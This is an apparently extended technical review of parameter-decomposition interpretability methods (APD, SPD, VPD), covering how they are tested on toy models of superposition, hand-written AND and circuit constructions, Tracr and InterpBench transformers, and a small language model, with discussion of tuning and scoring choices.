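The positions match the expected circuit almost exactly. In the first layer, m supplies the query and the first s supplies the key and value. In the second layer, the last s supplies the query and m supplies the key and value. The subcomponents add up to the original weights almost perfectly, and the network gives nearly the same predictions when it keeps only the important ones. Christensen and Riggs Smith also removed pieces of the singular value decomposition one at a time, always choosing the piece whose removal did the least damage. SPD matched the original output with fewer pieces.

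### What the counts reveal about the task

This circuit may not closely resemble an induction head in a language model, because it has only one rank-one subcomponent each for the query and key. An attention score is then the product of one number from the attending position and one from the position it attends to, so all positions with a positive query number rank the earlier positions in the same order. Such a head can make every position attend to the token s, but it can't make each position attend to its immediate predecessor.

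Christensen and Riggs Smith interpret the first-layer key subcomponent as matching each token to the position after it. As evidence, they found that attention from m to the first s fell from 1.0 to 0.094 when they left position information out of the query for m. But attention would also fall if position information merely made the query number large and positive, whatever the position. Later tokens might then attend to s as well, so the second layer would need some other cue, such as position, to distinguish m from them.

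The toy transformer can use this shortcut because the repeated token is always s. One subcomponent is enough for the first-layer value, which only has to record that the previous token was s. A language model has to recognise repetitions of thousands of different tokens, so its first-layer head must carry the identity of the previous token and its second-layer head must compare identities, which takes many ranks.

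Copying m is the only step in the task that requires many ranks. The second-layer value matrix has to carry the identity of one token out of 128, and SPD used 11 subcomponents for it, about five on each input. Christensen and Riggs Smith give this reason for the higher number, but their expected circuit specifies only which position the matrix should read, not how many subcomponents it should have.

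This matrix has at least two plausible decompositions. It could be one copying mechanism that the network always needs as a whole, like the identity matrix in the toy model of superposition, or it could contain one mechanism per token, as Bushnaq and colleagues expect of a language model's embedding matrix. The second is unlikely to show up here, because 128 token directions overlap heavily in 16 dimensions and SPD had only 100 subcomponents to work with. But SPD's decomposition doesn't fit the first either, since fewer than half of its 11 pieces are important at a time. The correct decomposition is therefore unknown for the only matrix in this network with a higher-rank mechanism.

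The decomposition also fails to reproduce the first layer's attention pattern. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and decomposed networks' patterns is 0.385 in the first layer and only 0.002 in the second. Part of this mismatch may be harmless. When a query has no important subcomponents, all its scores are zero and the softmax spreads attention evenly over the available positions. The first-layer query is important only at m, so the decomposed network attends evenly almost everywhere else, which doesn't affect the prediction. But the second-layer query is also important at only one position, so this explanation is consistent with the second layer's low divergence only if the original second layer already attended almost evenly at the other positions.

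Christensen and Riggs Smith say that the ground truth is difficult to establish even for small transformers, and that their evidence comes largely from ablations. SPD's training objective also relies on ablations, so a transformer whose algorithm has already been worked out from its weights would give a more independent standard. Researchers have done this for small transformers that learn modular addition, for example.

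The toy transformer also can't test mechanisms that span several heads, because each of its layers has only one head. When a layer has several heads, their query matrices can be stacked into one large matrix, and a rank-one piece of that matrix can write to several heads at once. Bushnaq and colleagues report finding such subcomponents in the VPD paper, but they found them in a language model, where nobody knows which components are correct.

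## Networks written by hand or compiled from a program

Building the algorithm into the network removes the main doubt about trained test networks, but the tester still has to decide how to divide the network's weights into components.

### Four functions behind four switches

In an appendix to the APD paper, Braun and colleagues describe a network they wrote by hand. Its inputs are a number x between 0 and 5 and four control bits, each of which is 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. Each bit switches on one function of the form a·cos(bx + c) + d·sin(ex + f) + g, with random coefficients, and the network outputs the sum of the functions that are on.

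The network has two layers of ReLU neurons that add their output to a running sum. Each ReLU neuron can only produce a ramp, so ten neurons, usually spread over both layers, approximate each function by a line with several bends. The control bit works as a gate. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x + 10α − 12) outputs 0 when its bit α is 0, because x is at most 5. When α is 1, it outputs ReLU(x − 2), a ramp that starts at x = 2.

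No neuron serves two functions, so Braun and colleagues expected four components, each with the weights of one function's ten neurons. In the run they show, APD's components reproduce the four curves almost perfectly, and most of the weights in each component belong to one function. But some components contain weights that are zero in the original network, and two are missing the output weights of one layer, which ended up in other components. Braun and colleagues chose this run from many and reported that small changes in the settings led to very different results. They suspect that the hand-written weights and the simplicity loss, which is biased towards single layers, may both contribute to these problems.

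The output weights have a further problem. All the neurons write to the same entry of the running sum, so each layer's output matrix has only one nonzero row and therefore rank one. Splitting it by function turns one rank-one matrix into four. SPD's penalty counts the pieces that are important on each input, and it would slightly favour the undivided row. That row is needed whenever at least one function is on, which happens on 18.5% of inputs, so it adds an average of 0.185 pieces per input. Separate rows would add 0.2, the average number of functions that are on.

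Under APD's description-length rule, the correct number of components for this network could be four or five, even though the role of every weight is known. Giving the output weights their own component adds the bits for one more index whenever any function is on. If each function has neurons in both layers, it also saves 2α bits for every further function that is on at the same time, where α is now the number of bits per unit of rank. With 2 bits per index, the separate component gives a shorter description once α exceeds about 13.

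### Many AND gates in a few neurons

The gated network also doesn't test the hard case, in which functions share neurons. The compressed-computation network was meant to cover it but probably doesn't compute in superposition. Theorists have written down networks that do. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) start by noting that a single neuron can compute the logical AND of two inputs that are either 0 or 1, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both are 1 and otherwise 0. Their task, universal AND, is to compute the AND of every pair among m inputs. With one neuron per pair, seven inputs would take 21 neurons.

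A small example shows how seven neurons can be enough. Each neuron adds up four of the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU. The groups of four are 1256, 1247, 1357, 1346, 2345, 2367 and 4567, so that every pair of inputs occurs together in exactly two groups. To read off the AND of a pair, we average the two neurons that read both inputs. If inputs 1 and 2 are on and the rest are off, only the neurons 1256 and 1247 output 1, and some of the readings are:

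| Pair | Neurons that read both | Average | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1256, 1247 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 5 | 1256, 1357 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 and 6 | 1256, 4567 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1357, 1346 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 20 wrong pairs, ten have a readout of 0.5 and ten have a readout of 0, so a threshold of 0.75 separates them from the right pair. The same holds whichever two inputs are on. But the scheme depends on sparse inputs. If inputs 1, 2 and 3 are all on, the readout for the pair 1 and 4 is also 1, although input 4 is off.

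Hänni and colleagues reduce the interference by averaging over many more neurons. In a layer of d neurons, each neuron reads each input at random with probability log²m/√d. Two inputs then share about log⁴m neurons, and a third input reaches only a fraction log²m/√d of these. That fraction goes to zero as the layer gets wider. They prove that for a fixed limit on the number of active inputs, the width needed to bring every reading within ε of the correct value grows only as a power of log m. If the inputs arrive in superposition, one layer needs about √m neurons, ignoring logarithms. In deep networks the errors would compound, so they alternate the AND layers with layers that clean up the noise, which requires a width of about m^(2/3).

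They also prove that ANDs can be read in the same way from a wide enough layer with random weights, even though nobody built them in and no later layer needs to use them. A tester who treats every readable quantity as a mechanism would therefore find mechanisms in a network that has learned nothing.

The seven-neuron layer computes 21 gates, but its input matrix splits into seven components, one column per input. When two inputs are on, the network needs two of these columns. The matrix can't be split into one component per gate because the gates share weights. For example, neuron 1256 serves six gates, three of which use input 1. Each of the three needs a weight of 1 from input 1, so their components would add up to 3, but the actual weight is 1. If each gate received a third of the weight instead, the component for inputs 1 and 2 would give the neuron ⅓ + ⅓ − 1, which is negative, so the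 neuron would stay off. Parameter linearity, the assumption that mechanisms add up in parameter space, therefore holds for the columns but not for the gates. A method that returned seven components would be right about the weights, even though the designer had 21 gates in mind.

### How much can fit

The seven-neuron layer always computes the same 21 ANDs, and its user picks out the ones they want. A network that computes a particular selection of ANDs has to store that selection in its weights. Adler and Shavit (2024) use this in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* to derive a lower bound on the network's size.

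Suppose a network must compute a list of 1,000 different ANDs, chosen from the 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs. There are about 2 to the power 12,100 possible ordered lists, and different lists require different weights, so the weights must hold at least about 12,100 bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is about 1,500 weights, which would fit into a single matrix for 39 neurons. In general, computing m′ such outputs takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. Storing features without computing on them takes far fewer neurons, and the number that a layer can store may grow exponentially with its width.

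Adler and Shavit's proof makes no assumptions about the activation function or the connections, and a version of it allows some errors. They also construct a network that comes close to the limit, computing the ANDs without error using about √m′ × log m′ neurons, as long as only a small, fixed number of inputs are on at once.

### Many small networks inside a large one

Real mechanisms presumably do more than compute ANDs. In *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), Bushnaq and Mendel generalised the idea to packing many small neural networks (circuits) into one large network. Their error calculation for several layers was wrong, and the paper has carried a notice of the error since August 2025. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) gives a corrected version with a different embedding.

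In the corrected version, T circuits, each with d neurons per layer, share a network with D neurons per layer, where D is smaller than T × d. Only z circuits are active at a time.

1. The construction copies each circuit neuron onto S neurons of the large network. Neurons from the same circuit never share a large neuron, and neurons from two different circuits share at most one.
2. To read a circuit neuron, it averages the S copies.
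3. For every circuit, it forms a large weight matrix that reads the circuit's neurons, applies the circuit's own weights and writes the result to the copies in the next layer. The large network's weight matrix is the sum of these T matrices.

The third step is exactly what parameter decomposition assumes. The T matrices are the ground-truth components, each with a rank of at most d in each layer. Every weight matrix has them except the first, which is an identity matrix because the construction applies each circuit's first weights outside the network, when it sets up the input.

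Errors build up in two steps. An active circuit writes to its neurons, and inactive circuits that share one of these neurons receive a faint false signal. In the next layer, the weights of the inactive circuits process this signal and pass some of it back to the active circuit. A circuit's weights remain in the network when it is switched off, so this noise depends on T and not only on z. Its typical size is

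√((l − 1) · z · T · d²/D²) at layer l, from the second layer onwards.

The ReLU keeps the error that small by blocking neurons that only inactive circuits use, as long as their noise stays below a threshold. Without this blocking, the error would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer. For the worst-case error to stay small, T can be at most about D²/(z²d²), ignoring logarithms. The circuits therefore can't have more weights in total than the large network. This agrees with Adler and Shavit's bound, in which the number of features also grows roughly with the square of the width.

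*Rotations in Superposition* reports a test of the corrected construction with real weights. The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer and held 557 circuits of four neurons each. When its switch is on, each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector five times by its own fixed angle. Two of the circuit's neurons remove small errors from the switch's value, α, by computing ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5), which is exactly 0 for α between 0 and 0.25 and exactly 1 for α between 0.75 and 1.

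With one circuit active, the average circuit did better than guessing for four of the five rotations, and all 557 circuits did so for two. With three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation. For the last rotation with one circuit active, the error formula for this network predicts a mean squared error of about 0.03, but the average circuit did no better than guessing, which gives an error of 1. The noise had grown strong enough to switch on neurons that should have stayed off, and these let through more noise. The post calls this cascade a "seizure". The capacity formula, without its logarithms, would allow 62,500 circuits of this size, but the network was already close to failing at 557, less than 1% of that number.

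The circuits in this test also differ from the assumptions of the 2025 calculation because they share most of their weights. To stop the shared part from adding up to a systematic error, the construction subtracts a small constant wherever a circuit has no connection. Summed over all the circuits, these constants form a uniform, low-rank background that belongs to no particular circuit. A decomposition could return this background as a separate component or divide it among the 557 circuits. If it were divided, only a small share of it would be kept on an input that used one circuit. Although the network is hand-written and its algorithm is certain, a tester would still need to decide how a decomposition should treat the background.

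*Rotations in Superposition* tests whether the circuits run, but not whether a method can recover them. Neither the APD paper nor the SPD paper tests a network of this type. Such a network would suit both methods well, since its components share neurons and a tester could score each one against a known matrix.

### Whether training finds similar weights

A method could pass such a test and still fail on trained networks. Evidence is mixed on how much handwritten or compiled networks have in common with trained ones. Adler and Shavit report that a later study found one of their techniques in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. The technique sends the inputs of each AND to a set of neurons assigned to that output, and the sets for different outputs overlap.

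*Compressed Computation: Dense Circuits in a Toy Model of the Universal-AND Problem* (2025) studies the universal AND problem in a trained layer. Despite its name, the paper is not about the network of 100 ReLU functions. The trained layer's circuits are dense, whereas in the constructions each gate or circuit uses only a small share of the neurons.

A preliminary experiment in *Circuits in Superposition 2* may explain the difference. Linda, who co-wrote the post, trained networks with a single computational layer, and their circuits did not connect sparsely to the neurons. When she added noise to the inputs, to imitate what a later layer would receive, the connections became sparse. A one-layer network has no noise from earlier layers to filter out, so training puts less pressure on it to keep its circuits separate. If this is right, the trained one-layer networks in most decomposition tests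 differ from deep networks in an important way, and a hand-written deep network may be more realistic in this respect. However, the experiment used squared error, which Linda considers a poor loss for encouraging superposition.

Large models may also hold fewer circuits than the constructions allow. Lucius Bushnaq remarks in *Rotations in Superposition* that, in very early results from decomposing models like GPT-2 Small, a layer rarely seemed to have more rank-one pieces than neurons. One possible reason is that facts with the same answer share a circuit. For example, a model doesn't need two independent lookups to output "Paris" as the location of the Eiffel Tower and as the capital of France.

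### Programs compiled into transformers

All the networks so far in this section consist of ReLU layers. For transformers, researchers can start from a program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates programs in RASP, a small language for sequence operations, into transformer weights. The compiler turns operations that act on each position separately into MLP layers, and operations that gather values from other positions into attention heads.

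One program for Tracr computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the text "xacx" the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles the program in six steps.

1. It draws the program as a graph, with one node for the variable "is this token an x?" and another for the fraction.
2. It works out which values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the text length are limited.
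3. It translates each node separately, using a library of hand-designed blocks. The first node becomes an MLP and the second an attention head that averages over the current and earlier positions.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers in an order that respects their dependencies.
5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the running sum, at right angles to all the others.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

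The running sum of the resulting network has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input and 2 hold the program's variables. Transformers alternate attention and MLP layers, so the compiler adds an empty layer at the start and another at the end.

This network would be an easy test in one way, because no two variables overlap and someone could take it apart by looking at the nonzero entries, without any decomposition method. Lindner and colleagues also compress compiled networks. They freeze the weights and train a single projection matrix that maps the running sum into fewer dimensions, and every layer reads and writes through that matrix. Gradient descent drops features that the program doesn't need and stores less important ones in superposition. The original weights stay known, so a tester could work out what each planted piece becomes after compression.

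However, the lines of a program need not match the components that parameter decomposition is meant to find. Tracr builds many MLP layers as lookup tables. For example, a program that sorts numbers counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, and an MLP then turns that count into a place in the sorted order. This is one step in the program, but a table for ten possible counts has ten entries, and each position in the text uses only one of them. A method designed to use few active components per input should split the table into its ten entries. Bushnaq and colleagues would probably accept this split, since they expect a similar one for a language model's embedding matrix. But it would look like excessive splitting if scored against the program.

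*InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 transformers with more realistic weights than Tracr's. They are trained by gradient descent with strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which forces them to follow a given circuit. The circuits for 85 of them come from Tracr. The other transformer, which has 6 layers with 4 heads each, follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for GPT-2. That circuit predicts who receives something in a sentence that mentions two people.

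The training works by swapping values between texts. If we run the letter-counting program on "xacx" but replace its "is this an x?" variable with the values from "aacx", the last answer changes from 1/2 to 1/4. The researchers assign this variable to one MLP in the new network and train the network so that swapping that MLP's output between the two texts changes the final answer in the same way. Swapping the outputs of parts outside the circuit should have no effect.

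InterpBench specifies what each attention head and MLP does, but not how the weights inside it do it. It could therefore show whether a decomposition method finds the right heads and layers, and whether the method wrongly relies on parts outside the circuit. It couldn't show whether the method divides an MLP's weights correctly, because the correct division isn't known. InterpBench's weights are more realistic than Tracr's, but only Tracr's are fully understood. Both are older than APD, but neither the APD paper nor the SPD paper uses them.

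### Real weights and interference weights

Another approach is to specify only the function that a network should imitate and let training find the weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) use it in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a note they present as preliminary, to study how superposition blurs the connections between features.

Virtual weights give the total effect of one feature on another through the layers between them. In the toy model of superposition, they are the entries of WᵀW, the dot products between columns of W. The network's task is only to copy each feature, so the virtual weights between different features are interference.

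Olah and colleagues propose two definitions that make this precise. Under the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and the corresponding weight in an ideal network that has room for every feature. The second is based on how much the loss rises when a single virtual weight is deleted. In the idealised pentagon, deleting feature 1's weight to itself makes that feature's output zero, which causes a large loss. Deleting the weight of 0.447 between neighbouring features 1 and 2 does no harm when only one feature is present. When both are present at strength 1, deleting it improves the affected feature's output from 1.447 to the correct value of 1. This weight is therefore interference under both definitions.

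Nobody can delete one of the pentagon's virtual weights on its own, because all 25 come from the 10 numbers in W, and changing any of these numbers changes several virtual weights at once.

Real and interference weights would be easy to separate if interference weights were always small. To get a harder case, Olah and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a larger, sparse one, y = ReLU(Ax + v). The matrix A connects 128 features to each other. It has eight blocks, and only a tenth of the entries inside them are nonzero, giving about 205 real connections. The small network has 4,096 weights, not counting biases, and must pass everything through 16 dimensions. Its virtual weights form a matrix with 16,384 entries, in which real and interference weights overlap in size.

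Training the network twice from different starting points helps to tell real weights from interference weights. In the simpler copying network, the real weights were large and positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. With a large model, this would require a second training run and a way to match features between the two runs.

The two definitions also require too much computation for large models, because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features would have 100 trillion virtual weights. Olah and colleagues therefore tested signals that are easier to compute, such as a weight's size, its average effect on its target and how often it has any effect. They counted a weight as real if deleting it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The signals looked much more promising when they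 weighted each real connection by its importance than when they counted all real connections equally, so a method that misses some weak connections may still find most of the important ones.

Olah and colleagues also question parameter linearity. Suppose a network has to double two features and stores them as opposite directions in a single dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature had its own doubling mechanism and the mechanisms added up, the weight would be 4. They suggest that shared weights may sometimes behave more like the largest of the individual weights than like their sum, as happens in the seven-neuron AND layer above. One can treat the doubling example as having a single doubling component, but they find this less natural when features share a weight only in part, as in the network that imitates A.

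They didn't run a parameter decomposition on that network, and it is unclear what one should find. The 205 connections in A are known for certain, but if they share weights in this way, there may be no set of 205 components that adds up to the small network's weights.

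## How the known answer enters the tuning, grouping and scoring

Testers who know the correct components can use them when running a test as well as when scoring it. Every decomposition method has settings that researchers must choose, and Braun and colleagues say that APD often needed extensive tuning before it found the correct solution. On a language model, where the correct solution is unknown, nobody could tell when tuning had found it. The value of the toy results therefore depends partly on where the testers relied on the known answer and what they could have used instead.

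### How many components APD keeps

APD needs a value for k, the average number of components it keeps per input. If every feature has its own component, the natural choice is the average number of features present per input, which a researcher can work out only by knowing the features. Braun and colleagues mostly used values near this average, but for the toy model of superposition with 40 features they used half that average.

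| Network | Average number of features or functions in use per input | k |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model of superposition, 5 features | 0.25 | 0.211 |
| Toy model of superposition, 40 features | 2 | 1 |
| Compressed computation, one or two layers | 1 | 1.28 |
| Hand-written network with four functions | 0.2 | 0.2217 |

On the compressed-computation network, k = 1 produced more components that serve two functions, while k = 1.28 produced more functions spread over several components. This happens because APD shares k across a whole batch. With k = 1 and a batch of 2,048 inputs, it keeps the 2,048 components with the highest attributions. A batch contains 2,048 active features on average, but about half of all batches contain more, and APD can then lower its error by fitting two functions into one component. With k = 1.28 it keeps 2,621 components, which is nearly always more than it needs, and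 it splits single functions across the extra ones.

Braun and colleagues picked k = 1.28 so that active features would almost never outnumber the components kept. They justify the choice for batches of 256 inputs, where it leaves a margin of about 4.5 standard deviations. But they list a batch size of 2,048 for the actual runs, where k = 1.10 would leave the same margin. An intermediate value might have reduced both faults, but they compare only 1 and 1.28.

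To detect functions spread over several components, Braun and colleagues switched on one feature at a time and checked whether a single component reproduced the output. A component that fully performs two functions would pass this check, so they refer readers to separate plots for that fault. The check also assumes that each feature should have one component. Without that assumption, a researcher could try many values of k and compare the output error, but the error should keep falling as k rises, so it wouldn't show where to stop. Braun and colleagues also tried replacing k with a penalty on the attributions. This worked less well in early experiments, and they don't know why.

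The testers also used the known answer to choose how many components to train, for example 130 for 100 functions. This use of the answer is easier to avoid. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues recommend starting with too many subcomponents and plotting their average causal importances after a trial run. The plot typically shows a sharp drop between the subcomponents the network uses and those it doesn't.

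### How strongly SPD penalises importance

SPD's counterpart to k is the coefficient on the importance loss, which sets how strongly training pushes the causal importances towards zero. Bushnaq and colleagues call it much more forgiving than k, but they varied it across networks, using 0.003 for the toy model with 5 features, 0.0001 for the one with 40, and 0.00001 for the one-layer compressed-computation network.

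For the compressed-computation network, they switched on one input at a time and plotted the causal importance of every subcomponent at coefficients that were too low, right and too high. When the coefficient was too low, several subcomponents of the input matrix became important for the same input. At the right value, each input had one important subcomponent. When the coefficient was too high, the importance of the matching subcomponent fell far below 1 and the reconstruction error rose.

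The known answer makes the right coefficient easy to recognise, but a researcher could probably have found it without the answer. The signs that a coefficient is too high are visible on any network. For example, the SPD paper lists as a general check that at least some importances should reach 1 on most inputs. A coefficient that is too low leaves more subcomponents active than necessary, so a researcher could raise it until the signs of a high coefficient appear. That point may be less clear on a language model, because interference between mechanisms makes it harder to distinguish a subcomponent that the network needs from one that has a small effect.

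A high coefficient also split the output matrix into about 100 pieces, but the VPD paper gives a reason to disregard this result. SPD's causal importance function could return values slightly below zero, so the masks could be negative and add a subcomponent back with its sign reversed. When Bushnaq and colleagues prevented this, the splitting largely disappeared. The splitting was therefore mostly a fault in the training procedure, and the single output block seems to hold up over a wider range of settings than the SPD paper suggested.

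### Tuning without an answer

The SPD paper suggests several ways to choose settings for a network whose mechanisms are unknown. The decomposed network should perform almost as well as the original, and the remaining error should be no larger than the interference expected from idle mechanisms. But estimating that interference requires some idea of how many mechanisms the network has and how they overlap, which the decomposition is supposed to reveal.

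A third suggestion is to tune the method on parts of the network that researchers understand, such as a language model's embedding matrix. Researchers could also insert an identity matrix and check that the method returns it as one high-rank component. This gives a real network a known answer, but only for the inserted part, and settings that suit the identity matrix may not suit the layers around it. When Bushnaq and colleagues later decomposed a language model with VPD, they left out the embedding and unembedding matrices, which included the part with the clearest expected answer.

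The VPD paper instead gives a tuning recipe that relies on two measurements:

- the reconstruction error against an adversary that starts afresh on every batch, which is stricter than the one used in training;
- the average number of subcomponents with nonzero importance, which should be well below the rank of the original matrices.

Bushnaq and colleagues fix the coefficients of the two reconstruction losses at 0.5 each and tune the others. They raise the penalty on the remainder, the part of the weights that the subcomponents don't cover, until the error with all subcomponents switched on is negligible. The importance coefficient needs the most careful tuning. During training they lower the power p in the importance loss from 2, which is easier to optimise, to 0.4, which comes closer to counting the important subcomponents.

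They warn against relying on the error measured with the masks set equal to the causal importances, because including this error in the training loss could make it almost zero without the decomposition capturing any more of the original computation.

None of these steps requires knowing the correct components, so the recipe improves on tuning to match the known answer. However, it gives no rule for how much extra error to accept in exchange for fewer active subcomponents, and that choice affects how many mechanisms a researcher finds. The recipe is also based partly on experience with toy models, so known answers still influence it indirectly.

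### Grouping the pieces

In the toy tests, Bushnaq and colleagues grouped SPD's rank-one pieces by eye, which was easy because they knew the groups. Other networks need an algorithm, and the VPD paper introduces one that merges subcomponents step by step until the description length, the number of bits needed to list the active components, reaches its minimum.

As in the APD paper, the result depends on α, the number of bits per unit of rank. Suppose two rank-one pieces are each active on the same number of inputs, and a share s of those inputs is common to both. With C components, merging them shortens the description if

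s > 2α / (log₂C + 2α)

For C = 1,024, the pieces merge if they share more than 62% of their inputs at α = 8, or more than 90% at α = 45. Bushnaq and colleagues chose α by setting such a threshold for joint activity. They didn't explore other values carefully, because the individual subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret, and they rarely used the groups.

The method should handle the toy networks in the SPD paper well. The pieces of the inserted identity matrix are nearly always important together, as are the 50 pieces of the compressed-computation network's output matrix, so each set would merge at any reasonable α. Mechanisms that share only some of their inputs would be a harder test.

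The algorithm also compares subcomponents only at the same position in a text. The VPD paper gives the example of an induction head, whose query and key may never be important at the same position. In the small induction transformer from *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, the second-layer query is important at the last position and the second-layer key at the position of m, the token to be copied, so the algorithm would fail to group them. The first-layer query is also important at m, so the algorithm would probably group it with the second-layer key, although the two belong to different steps of the circuit.

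Grouping after training has another drawback. Suppose a mechanism has two pieces, and on an input where the mechanism is idle, one raises an output by 5 and the other lowers it by 5. Scaling both by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. But VPD trains them separately, and the adversary can remove one and keep the other, so the method has to count both as important. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes substantial problems in practice. They suggest that a future method could group the pieces during training.

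### Is the true decomposition the one with the lowest loss?

Even with fixed settings, SPD's results on the two-layer and three-layer networks depend on the random seed, which Bushnaq and colleagues think may be due to unlucky starting values. A tester who knows the correct decomposition can see which runs succeeded. Without the known answer, the obvious choice is the run with the lowest loss, which works only if the correct decomposition has the lowest loss.

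One toy model of superposition stores two features in one hidden dimension, pointing in opposite directions. Its weight matrix W is the single row (1, −1), and its output is ReLU(WᵀWx), with no bias. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, then WᵀWx is (1, −1), and the ReLU turns this into (1, 0). Feature 2 works the same way, so the network reproduces either feature exactly when it appears alone.

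By the usual argument, W has two mechanisms, the columns (1, 0) and (0, −1). But their sum is also a rank-one matrix, so SPD can return all of W as a single subcomponent. The two decompositions compare as follows:

1. Both add up exactly to W, so the faithfulness loss is zero.
2. Both reproduce the output under every allowed mask. The merged piece has an importance of 1 whenever either feature is present. With separate pieces, removing the idle one has no effect, because its reading is negative or zero.
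3. If one feature is present, the importance loss is 1 in both cases.
4. If both features are present at different strengths, the merged piece costs 1. The separate pieces cost 2, because removing either one changes the output.

SPD's loss is therefore never lower for the separate pieces than for the merged piece, and it is higher whenever the features occur together. The VPD paper gives the general argument that whenever the network needs the merged piece, it also needs at least one of the separate ones. The SPD paper claims that any importance coefficient above zero should make the desired decomposition optimal if there is no batch noise or rounding error and idle mechanisms have no effect on the output. The network with two opposite features meets these conditions, but the merged piece still has the lower loss.

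The pentagon network can't reveal this problem, because no two of its columns are opposite. Elhage and colleagues also found a trained network with four features in two opposite pairs. That network would have been a harder test, because its matrix has four columns but can be written as two rank-one pieces.

The VPD paper describes a larger case called ping pong superposition, in which layers of 21 neurons hold 64 rank-one circuits. Only one circuit is active at a time, and the circuits come in groups of eight that share their origin or target neurons. The circuits in each group add up to a rank-one matrix, so the importance loss does not favor separating them. Bushnaq and colleagues also saw signs of this problem in some VPD decompositions, where some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the number they read was strongly positive or strongly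 negative.

### What the frequency penalty changes

VPD adds a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often. A subcomponent that is fully important n times in a batch adds n × log₂(1 + n), divided by the batch size, to the penalty. This grows slightly faster than n, so one subcomponent that is important 100 times adds more to the penalty than two that are important 50 times each.

Suppose a batch contains 1,000 inputs, and each of the two opposite features is present in 50 of them, never together. Before dividing by 1,000, the losses are:

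| Decomposition | Importance loss | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One merged piece | 100 | 100 × log₂101 ≈ 666 |
| Two separate pieces | 50 + 50 = 100 | 2 × 50 × log₂51 ≈ 567 |

The importance loss is the same for both, and the frequency penalty favours the separate pieces.

If the features sometimes occur together, the importance loss favours one merged piece, while the frequency loss favours separate pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest setting the frequency coefficient to about half the importance coefficient. With that ratio, the separate pieces have a lower total loss only if the features share fewer than about 10 of their 50 inputs, or 20%. In a batch 100 times as large, the limit falls to about 12%, because the logarithm counts occurrences in the batch. Each doubling of the batch adds about 1 to each logarithm, which has the same effect here as raising the importance coefficient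 by half. The frequency penalty therefore solves the problem for features that rarely occur together, but it introduces another threshold, which depends on the coefficients and the batch size.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the logarithm. A subcomponent that matters on more inputs has more chances to cause errors, so its weights need more precision to keep the total error fixed. The number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of how often the subcomponent matters. However, they say they chose the formula largely by experiment and are not confident that it is optimal.

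The penalty also builds in an assumption about what a mechanism is. Suppose a designer gives a network the row (1, 1) to add two inputs, and regards this as one step. If the inputs rarely occur together, the penalty splits the row into (1, 0) and (0, 1), just as it splits the opposite pair. I don't think the weights determine which description is right, because both sum to the same row and survive the same ablations, so the tester has to decide.

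### Which errors the scores leave hidden

The merged piece wouldn't show up in the published scores either. Each of its columns equals the matching column of W, so the cosine match and the length match would both be 1.

| Score | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine match (MMCS) | Columns that point the wrong way | Wrong lengths, merged pieces |
| Length match (ML2R) | Columns that are too short or too long on average | Merged pieces, length errors that cancel out |
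| Neuron contributions | Functions assigned to the wrong neurons, shrinkage | Leakage onto other outputs, connections between layers, merged pieces |
| Ablation of unneeded components | Parts of a function stored in the wrong component, leakage | Merged pieces, failures that require a rare combination of ablations |

The formulas for neuron contributions in both the APD and SPD papers take the maximum over components. If the maximum is taken separately for each neuron, a function split over several components could still look complete, as long as each neuron's contribution is not split between components.

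Of the four tests, only the ablation test checks what the other components do to the output. It exposed APD components that partly served a second function. But if a component serves two functions completely, the tester keeps it for both, so the error doesn't rise. The test also needs a list matching components to inputs, and the testers took that list from the expected answer.

A better check for merged pieces is to switch on each feature alone and see whether any subcomponent is important for more than one feature. On a toy network this takes a single plot, like those in the SPD paper. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. A researcher would instead have to go through the texts on which a subcomponent is important, and compare those where it reads a strongly positive number with those where it reads a strongly negative one.

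## What carried over to language models

The true parts of a language model are unknown, so researchers can only test a decomposition indirectly. They can measure how well the model predicts text while they ablate the parts it supposedly doesn't need, check whether two training runs find the same parts, or change a part and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. The toy tests suggested that SPD's random masks would be enough to find the right parts, that spare subcomponents would stay unused, and that ablating idle parts would barely affect the output. On a small language model, only the expectation about spare subcomponents clearly held.

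### From one layer to a whole model

Christensen and Riggs Smith, who decomposed the toy induction transformer, also applied SPD to one of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. Bushnaq and colleagues point out in the VPD paper that no earlier use of SPD had measured how much the worst permitted ablations change the output. The toy results had given little reason to measure this, because SPD had recovered nearly perfect columns with random masks alone.

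The test model for VPD was a transformer with 67 million weights, trained on part of the Pile, a large text collection. It has four layers, each with six attention heads and 3,072 MLP neurons, and a 768-dimensional residual stream. More than half of the weights are in the embedding matrix, which also serves as the unembedding and was not decomposed. The remaining 28 million or so are in 24 matrices, six per layer, with query, key, value and output matrices for attention and input and output matrices for the MLP.

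VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were still "alive", meaning that their causal importance averaged more than one in a million. On average, 205 subcomponents had an importance above zero at each position in a text, which is 2.1% of those alive.

| Layer | Subcomponents alive | Important at an average position |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
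| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
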